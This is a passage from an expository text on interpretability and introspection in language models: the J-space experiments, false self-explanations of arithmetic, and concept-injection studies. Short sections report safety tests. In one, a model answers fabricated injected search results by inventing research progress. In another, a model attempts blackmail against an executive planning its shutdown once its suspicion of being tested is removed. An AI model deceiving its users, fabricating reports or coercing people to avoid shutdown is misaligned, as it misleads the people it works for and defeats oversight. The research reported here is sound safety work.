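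The methods search for components that meet several requirements at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input. The two-weight network shows why adding up is not enough. The split (2, 0) + (0, 1) adds up correctly, but both inputs need both parts. With (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5), each input needs only one part. This split makes the second weight, 1, the sum of 1.5 and −0.5. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early version of the approach, acknowledges that giving a positive weight a negative share may seem odd, and notes that established ways of splitting up tables of numbers do the same.

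Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach from toy problems to a small but complete language model, with 67 million weights in four layers. On each input, removing all or part of any combination of components that the model doesn't need should leave the output unchanged. Earlier work had checked this with random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversarial procedure to search for the most damaging removals, and trained the components to withstand them.

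Many of the resulting pieces had functions that a person could describe. Two of them together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Others help choose between "his" and "her" or close a bracket. The pieces often spanned several attention heads, the units built into the model's design, so examining one head at a time would have found only fragments. The researchers also manually rewrote the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they expected. This result is stronger evidence than the descriptions, because a plausible description can be wrong.

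A method that looks for simple, seldom-used pieces will tend to find such pieces, so the main evidence that they are real is that the model still works when the other pieces are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues are also cautious, and remark in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The search succeeded on a model with 67 million weights, but it may not succeed on models in everyday use, which have billions.

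### What could correspond to a sentence

Weights are not sentences, but parts of them can correspond to sentences even when storage is distributed. In the weights (2, 1), for example, the part (1.5, 1.5) corresponds to "the input (1, 1) gives 3", because subtracting it removes only that fact. The correspondence found so far in language models is rougher. Editing a single fact also changes other outputs, and the pieces of the small model match fragments of grammar more readily than anything a person would call a belief.

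Budding separates knowledge that takes tools and interpretation to describe from knowledge that could not be described even in principle. These are close to the third and fourth grades of reportability. She adds that what can be described depends partly on the describer's concepts, so a structure that can't be described in everyday language may be easy to state in technical terms. The piece that detects "it is" belongs in the third grade, at least for now, because researchers found it only through a laborious search and nobody has shown that the model could report it when asked.

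Much of this matters less than it seems to for the claim that honest reporting takes little extra effort. A model can say where the Eiffel Tower is without anyone locating that fact in its weights, because running the network produces the answer. Whether the weights have separate parts matters when somebody asks what an answer was based on. If the weights can be divided into parts that are needed on some inputs and removable on others, it makes sense after all to ask whether the closed hotel played a role in Clouseau's conclusion. Removing a part can still mislead. If Clouseau would have reached the same conclusion from the train alone, deleting his knowledge of the hotel changes nothing, even if he had used it. His memory holds both clues whichever one he uses, and a network's weights also stay the same from one answer to the next, so finding out what a particular answer drew on also requires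 looking at the activations that produced it.

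## Which of its internal contents can a language model put into words?

While a language model processes a text, its activations hold far more information than its answers express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and fifteen colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for finding the part of this information that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers tested what this part does, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by changing it and observing the effect on the model's answers.

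### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a method for labeling patterns of activations in a language model with words. If a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", either immediately or later, the lens labels that pattern "spider".

1. Run the model on a text and record its list of numbers at position t after layer ℓ. Call this list h(ℓ, t).
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each of those numbers would change the last layer's list, at the same position and at every later one. The results fill a square table called a Jacobian. Each entry is the change in one final number per unit of change in one earlier number.
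3. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives a single table for the layer:

   J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), where t′ is t or any later position

4. To read an activation from a new text, multiply it by this table and apply the model's own last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary:

   scores = W × norm(J(ℓ) × h(ℓ, t))

Here W is the fixed table of weights the model uses to score tokens, and norm is a rescaling it applies first. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words.

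Suppose a model has only two numbers at each position and a vocabulary of two words, "spider" and "web". On average, raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 3 and the score of "web" by 1. Raising the second number by 1 raises the score of "web" by 2 and leaves "spider" unchanged. If we ignore the rescaling, the activation (2, 0.5) gives "spider" a score of 3 × 2 = 6 and "web" a score of 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so "spider" ranks first. The J-lens vector for "spider" is (3, 0), which is how much each number counts towards that word's score.

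The averaging separates the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce from its effect in any one text. An activation that stands for France raises the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals and of "French" in a question about languages. Over a thousand texts, these specific effects should largely average out, leaving "France".

An older method, the logit lens, skips the table J and scores tokens directly from the middle layers. It finds much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers, but mostly fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's next token from each layer, and it tends to show the final answer early. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars",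 then "red". The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but the researchers count this in its favour because they wanted to see the steps before the answer.

### From the lens to the J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, and there are more tokens than numbers in an activation. With enough J-lens vectors you could build any activation, so the researchers limit how many they use. They define the J-space as everything you can make by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in non-negative amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match you can make this way, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

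The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. It is also confined to the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it gives the next token. In between, it lists words related to what the model is working on, many of which appear in neither the text nor the answer.

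### Soccer and rugby

To test whether the model's reports come from the J-space, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said "Soccer". They then ran the model again, replaced the "Soccer" vector in its activations with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, and changed nothing else. The model said "Rugby". They repeated this in fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, and always swapped in an item that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

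Other parts of the activations might also carry the concept and drive the report equally well. To check, the researchers made a pattern for each concept without using the lens, by recording the activation just before the model responded to a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each pattern into its J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part carried a median of only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Before swapping either part, the researchers scaled the changes to the same size.

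| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept's pattern | 59% |
| Remainder of the pattern | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

The last row explains the 5% above it. Changing the remainder can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, and the model can report it from there. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels throughout the network, changing the remainder had no effect on the report.

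They also tested whether the model could report something it was not about to say anyway. They told it that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While it read the question, they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. In most trials the model named the planted word where the question called for an answer, and the added vector didn't make it say the word earlier in its reply. This fits the idea that the J-space holds things the model could say, not only what it will say next.

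### Steps that never appear in the answer

The J-space also affects answers that do not name its contents. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

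Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers used "spider" to work out the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector worked only because it happened to contain a little of "8".

The researchers again made patterns for the hidden steps without using the lens, and split each pattern into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space fixed. So the remainder matters more here than when the model was naming a sport, but most of its influence still passes through the J-space.

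A single word in the J-space can serve several purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Overall, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the vectors for number words do not match.

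### Counting characters without a number

The character count that guides line breaks is the best example of information the model uses without having it ready to say. The researchers took eleven short passages with a fixed line width and gave the model three tasks. It had to continue the passage, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count when written as a word. They looked for numbers among the lens's top three tokens at each position. They also exchanged the vectors for all the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties and ran each task again. The results for one passage were:

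| Task | Positions where a number appeared in the J-space | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages gave the same pattern. The model did all three tasks correctly in nearly every trial. Numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-space when the model was only continuing the text, and most common when it had to find the first letter. The answer to that task contains no number, so the lens must have been picking up a number the model needed to find the letter, rather than one it was about to say.

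The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because the J-space contained no number. The swap therefore had almost nothing to exchange and could hardly have moved the break. In the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, overwriting the internal count did move the line breaks. Together, the two studies suggest that the lens doesn't detect the count in the form the model uses for wrapping.

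### Writing Spanish without consulting "Spanish"

An experiment with languages avoids this weakness because the language's name was in the J-space throughout. The model was given eight passages, with four kinds of task for each. For a Spanish passage, it had to name the language, answer questions that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks.

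The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the question. The model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and asked for the currency before the euro, it named the franc instead of the peseta. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

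The word "Spanish" was therefore available during continuation, but the model could continue the passage without it. The swap did not change the passage, so the model could still draw on the Spanish words in it. Similarly, a person can keep speaking Spanish without thinking of the word "Spanish". The result shows that naming a language and writing in it depend on different things inside the model, but it is not evidence that the model uses one hidden fact, "this is Spanish", for both.

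Whether a label appears in the J-space can depend on the question the model is asked. In one test, a passage broke off where an adjective should come next. When the researchers asked only for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared there while the model was reading the same passage. Tests with verb tense and British spelling had similar results.

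A label in the J-space can also disagree with what the model has detected in the text. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-space. They also measured whether the model was treating the code as Python, using a measure taken from activations on real examples with the J-space part removed. This measure hardly moved. They found the opposite mismatch with verb tense. Real past-tense sentences raised the measure of tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. So a word in the J-space shows what the model is ready to produce in words about a text, which may differ from the properties of the text that guide its next word.

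### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the J-space's strongest contents by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply deleting the answer. The strongest version, which covered the widest band of layers, cut the model's accuracy on questions with a hidden step from near-perfect to near zero. It disturbed most predictions on ordinary text much less. Those it did disturb often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

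They then tested the model on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of removing the J-space's strongest contents | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, picking an answer out of a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Score fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, questions with a hidden step, translation, writing sonnets |
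| Much smaller when the model wrote out its working | School mathematics problems, answered directly or with written steps |

In the mathematics problems, a model that answers directly has to carry intermediate results from layer to layer. If it writes them down, it can read them back from the text. The researchers think this is why written reasoning held up better. Their explanation is reasonable, but they inferred it from the scores and didn't test it separately.

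The researchers describe the tasks that survive as automatic. Anthropic says recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, yet scores on trivia questions fell sharply while scores on multiple-choice exams held up. Producing an answer seems to need the J-space more than recognising one does. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space, and they admit that they often cannot predict which tasks will need it. That definition would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so the claim could not explain why those tasks survive.

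Some of the damage may also come from deleting words that the model was inclined to say later. The lens detects these words too, but the researchers spared only the tokens that were likely to come next. When Sonnet 4.5 writes a rhyming couplet, for example, its planned rhyme is in the J-space before it starts the second line. Deleting planned words would harm a sonnet or a summary even if the model's reasoning were intact.

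Removing part of the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, though still fluent. The same thing happened when the researchers asked it to imagine how a person feels when opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general. The experiment does not show whether anything the model says about its own experience is true.

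### Ready to say, but not said

A model does not always report what it could put into words. In one safety test of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated tester returned fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its reply and described invented research progress instead. While it was reading the results, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that it recognised an attempt to manipulate it. This looks more like knowledge the model withheld than tacit knowledge it was unable to report.

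Such unspoken contents can affect what the model does. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had the means to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" as it read the scenario. When the researchers removed these and related words from the J-space, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still usually refused on ethical grounds, so the suspicion that it was being tested explains only part of its good behaviour.

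### How much follows from the method?

The researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effects on words, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changes the words a model says. They acknowledge that some such link was to be expected. The weak effect of the remainder is only slightly more surprising. They obtained the remainder by removing the directions that, on average, do most to make the model say particular words, so it was likely, though not guaranteed, to have little effect in a particular context.

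Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs the model gives, and a character count appears when the model has to find a first letter. Neither result follows from the definition of the lens, so they are better evidence that the model uses the same contents for reasoning and for reporting.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with relevant ethical principles, but didn't train it on how to continue the tasks. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. In a second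 test, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. The training therefore changed the model's behaviour even when it wasn't asked to reflect, and much of that change depended on the vectors for words it was ready to say.

### Is the J-space like human awareness?

The word "workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of consciousness. It holds that many specialised systems in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the theory, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They called the study a landmark because it turns their theory into a mechanism that researchers can inspect and alter, but they also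 listed several differences between the J-space and the brain.

In people, information tends to enter awareness all at once or not at all, and Dehaene and Naccache wanted to see whether the J-space behaves the same way. While revising their paper, Anthropic's researchers added an experiment that blended the input numbers for two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other.

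Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space's capacity of about 25 words was large, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. A test suggested that the figure exaggerates how many separate ideas the J-space can hold. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, dozens of animal words appeared together, including some it had not reached yet, so they probably represented the single idea of animals.

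The brain also keeps information in its workspace by passing signals round in loops. A language model passes each token through its layers once and can loop only by reading its own output. These differences matter a great deal for whether a model could be conscious, which the study leaves open, but less for what it can report. The evidence about reporting comes from the swap experiments, which do not depend on the comparison with the brain.

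Independent replication matters more here because Anthropic was studying its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. His commentary appears alongside the neuroscientists' in the collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. His replication makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, but it covered only some of the findings and one model. Anthropic has released its code and prompts, so anyone with a suitable model can test the rest.

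### Outside the J-space is not the same as unsayable

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so the small size of the J-space doesn't establish that a model can put less than a tenth of its activations into words. "Blackmail" is more than one token, for example, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". The lens also gives an unordered list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of how the model relates them.

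To get round the limit on vocabulary, the researchers had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, stopping just before the word. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and compared them with the averages for other words. This let them read and change concepts that the original lens had missed. When they swapped the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not have this effect.

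The researchers also trained models to describe activations of Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. The phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10% limit found with single tokens, because the researchers measured variance differently and used another model. But it is another reason not to treat the size of the J-space as a measure of everything the model could say.

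Some content is probably hard for a model to report. The researchers found that much of what lies outside the J-space is bookkeeping, such as whether a token is the first digit of a page range in a citation. But a model might be able to report even that if asked, since the character count was absent from the J-space until the researchers asked for it, and the model then stated it correctly. Of the four grades of reportability, contents of the J-space are mostly ready to report now, while contents outside it could belong to any of the other three, and the lens alone cannot show which.

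### Did the model report the count it used?

Dehaene and Naccache described the character-count experiment as showing "the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". Anthropic's researchers interpret it in much the same way, but another explanation fits the results. The model broke lines in one run and answered the question in another. When asked, it might have counted the characters afresh, using a method unrelated to how it wraps lines. The correct answer and the appearance of numbers in the J-space fit both explanations equally well. Swapping the numbers changed the answer because it altered the count the model used to answer, but this doesn't show where the count came from.

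In a related experiment, the researchers asked models to keep track of line lengths as they read. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". For Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true length, depending on how the researchers phrased the request. We might expect the phrasing to matter less if the model only had to read off a count it was already keeping. But some of the requests were vague, and a count that is good enough for breaking lines may itself be only approximate, so the quality of the model's silent counting doesn't settle whether it was reading off an existing count.

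A direct test would combine the two studies by overwriting the count that a model uses for wrapping and then asking the model how long the line is. If the line break and the answer shifted by the same amount, both would depend on the same count. If only the line break shifted, the model would be answering from a separate calculation.

When someone asks why the model broke a line where it did, it matters whether the model consults the count that caused the break or recounts the characters. A model that recounts could correctly answer "because the line had reached 46 characters" without consulting the original count. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how long the line is, because the answer is right either way.

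## When a model explains how it reached an answer, is the account true?

A language model can give the right answer and then a false account of how it got there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example from addition, in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and followed the calculation through its layers.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any working, using two routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. Since one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

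When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had traced a different one. They also traced the answer the model gave in that conversation and found the same two routes. Unlike in the character-count experiment, the report here comes right after the calculation it describes.

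Anthropic warns that its tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so the model may use more than these two routes. The last-digit step does affect the answer, though. When the model was predicting a year in a text, the researchers replaced the step for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition from different material. When a training text contains an addition problem and its answer, gradient descent favours whatever weights produce the right digits, and the text doesn't show how to produce them in one pass. The explanations of addition in the training text come from people, who describe carrying the 1. A model that learned to continue such text would give the same schoolbook account however it actually added, without any intention to deceive.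 To lie about its method, the model would need the true method in a form it could state, and nothing in the traced routes suggests that it had one. Its account is closer to confabulation, like the shopper's praise for the fabric of the right-hand stockings.

The schoolbook account is still a good justification of the answer, because anyone can follow it and confirm that 95 is right. But it would mislead someone deciding when to trust the model. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so anyone who believed the account might expect the model to add thirty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. A method built from rough estimates and memorised pairs of digits may not work for numbers that long.

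Some of Claude's accounts of its calculations are true, but its written steps look like ordinary working whether they are true or not. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and researchers who traced its computation found it working out the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. On a harder problem that required the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the prompt included a hint about the final answer, Claude worked backwards from the hint to find a step that would lead to that answer.

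### Adding on circles

Research on another model suggests that schoolbook addition would be the wrong account there too. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds. (Goodfire is a company that studies the insides of neural networks.) The model represents each number as positions on several circles, rather like the hands of several clocks. Each circle records the remainder when the number is divided by a fixed amount. Applied to 36 + 59, the method works like this:

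| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum on that circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Remainder after dividing by 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The model works out all these small sums in parallel. Goodfire thinks it needs the smaller circles as well as the largest because large circles are imprecise. On the largest circle, the position for 95 is very close to those for 94 and 96, and the smallest circle rules both out because they are even. This resembles the way Claude computes the rough size and the exact last digit separately, although the two research groups used different methods on different models.

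Llama uses the same mechanism for months. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A person might count through the months. If Llama described that method, its explanation would be false even though its answer was correct. Part of the evidence for the circles is that the month changed when Goodfire moved the model's position on them. Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to do this, so it calls its account incomplete.

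### What an introspective report requires

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for saying that a model has reported on its internal state by introspection:

1. *Accuracy.* The description must be true.
2. *Grounding.* It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that says it is a language model because its training taught it to say so is accurate but has not looked.
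3. *Internality.* The influence must run inside the model. If the model works out its state by rereading what it has already written, a stranger could do the same.
4. *A representation of the state itself.* The model must register something about the state before it speaks. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model until it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because that is how such answers begin, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. It has named the state without having registered that it was in it.

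The addition account is inaccurate, and it probably fails the other criteria too. Anyone who read "36 + 59 = 95" could have given the same explanation, so it gives no sign that the model used information only it could access. To test grounding directly, researchers could change one of the model's routes to the answer and check whether the explanation changed too.

A model's report about itself can be accurate even if it relies on evidence that outsiders can also see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a dispute over whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its temperature after writing a sentence. Critics pointed out that a model told to write a factual sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it may be judging the sentence's style, as any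 reader could. They proposed a strict test of privileged access, under which a model's report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

### Asking models about grammar

Linguists learn about a speaker's grammar by asking which sentences sound right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether this works on models. Researchers can check a model's answers in a way they can't check a person's, because a model assigns a probability to every string of words. They can measure, for example, whether it is more likely to write "She told him to leave" than "She suggested him to leave".

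Song and colleagues took about 1,050 pairs of sentences, most of which included one sentence made ungrammatical by a small change. They measured the probability that each of 21 open models gave to each sentence, then asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English. Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they often got different pairs wrong. Agreement between the two methods was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

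The researchers then ran a form of the observer test, comparing each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical, such as those with the same design trained from different random starts. If a model consulted its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage for grammar or, in a second experiment, for predicting words.

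The test is strict and could miss a modest degree of self-access, because a twin that has learned almost the same grammar leaves little private knowledge to detect. The low agreement between the two methods is harder to dismiss. For models with at least 70 billion weights, direct answers about grammar were also more accurate than judgments based on the probabilities the models assigned, while the reverse was true for smaller models. One possible reason is that large models answer partly from what their training texts say about grammar, much as a native speaker might recite a textbook rule she doesn't always follow.

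### Predicting one's own answers

Models do better at predicting what they would say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical replies. For example, a model asked to complete the phrase "Early in 1931, the" might write "Kingdom of Nejd", whose second character is "i". In a separate conversation, the researchers described this task and asked the model for the second character of the reply it would give, without letting it write out the reply first.

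Before extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task left out of that training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To find out whether this depended on inside knowledge, they trained GPT-4o on examples of how Llama 3.1 70B behaves. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable and had seen the same number of examples. The researchers also changed a model's behaviour by training it on other tasks. Its predictions about itself followed the new behaviour, although the new training had included no questions about the model itself.

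Binder and colleagues suggest a natural explanation, self-simulation, in which the model may silently compute the reply it would give and then read off the reply's second character. People can similarly predict whether they would laugh at a joke by thinking of the joke. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders in predicting its replies, but it doesn't reveal how those replies came about. For example, a model could predict by simulation that it would answer 95 without gaining any information about the two routes that produced the answer.

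These results are compatible with the findings on grammar. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior and compared them with quite different models, while Song and colleagues tested untrained models against near twins. A near twin of Llama could perhaps have predicted Llama by simulating itself. Binder's trained models struggled when they had to predict something about a long reply such as a story, and the training didn't make them better at related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

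### Planting a thought

Lindsey put something into a model's activations and so did not have to guess what was in them. Neuroscientists cannot do this with people because, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, they have to act through what the participant sees or hears.

Lindsey made a pattern for a word such as "constellations" much as the J-space researchers made theirs without the lens. He then told a Claude model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it replied. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and reported the injection before correctly naming the concept. He required the report to come first to exclude cases where the model noticed its own strange choice of words.

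Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. In many of the failures it reported nothing. In one failure, an injection of "ocean" affected the model's wording even though it denied detecting anything. It replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often produced garbled or obsessive text.

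Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward saying yes. To check whether the model was claiming an injection only so it could mention the concept, he told it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. But the explanation he gave the model beforehand mattered a great deal. When he only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

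In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the text would have had no reason to judge them differently. The model's claim that it had intended the word therefore met the criteria of grounding and internality, but it was false, because the model had not produced the word. People with choice blindness likewise accept a face they rejected, although the photograph in front of them is what misleads them.

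Lindsey says the evidence supports only the model's detection and naming of the concept. When the model adds that a thought feels "overly intense", it may be making that up. He also says his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, a representation of the state itself.

### Is it introspection or a general alarm?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), the most thorough critique of this research, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that evidence for introspection must meet two conditions. It must show privileged access, which means that the model could not have answered from its input alone. It must also show second-order computation, which means that the model represents something about its internal state and doesn't just respond to it.

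Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, other researchers chose a pattern in a model's activations and sorted sentences into two groups by how strongly each sentence produced it. They showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did well, apparently by reading its activations. But Singh and colleagues found that a very simple classifier matched or beat the model using only the numbers that represent each token before the model processes them. When they chose a pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

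Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of whether models can report when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned, for example when it states that the capital of France is Rome. Two models assigned each case to one of three levels of conflict and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time. These experiments therefore don't establish privileged access, though the researchers accept that better versions might.

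Concept injection meets the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that the model might be detecting that something is wrong without detecting what. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Claude was not available for this kind of experiment, so they used two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both gave results like Lindsey's in the original design, but they often reported an injected thought in the new trials too. When the models could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and nothing, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose the last option.

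The first result is less damaging than it looks. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi has some reason to say that somebody put a thought in its mind, especially if its only other option is to say that nothing happened. The three-way test is fairer, and the models failed it.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can often tell that something is unusual but can't reliably name the injected concept, and tend to guess common words. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that injections can push a model towards answering yes. Lindsey controlled for this in Claude by asking unrelated questions, but that doesn't rule it out in other models.

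### Two groups of attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a task in September 2026 to meet several of these objections (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*). The prompt contained ten labelled words or word pieces. The researchers injected a concept into the activations at one of them, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". A general tendency to say yes would not help it choose among ten positions. The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own words. The figures below are averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

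| Model | Named the right position after an injection (guessing: 10%) | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Zou and colleagues tested the models on concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the first column overstates how well the models would do on concepts in general. The labels also made a large difference. When the positions were labeled with shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

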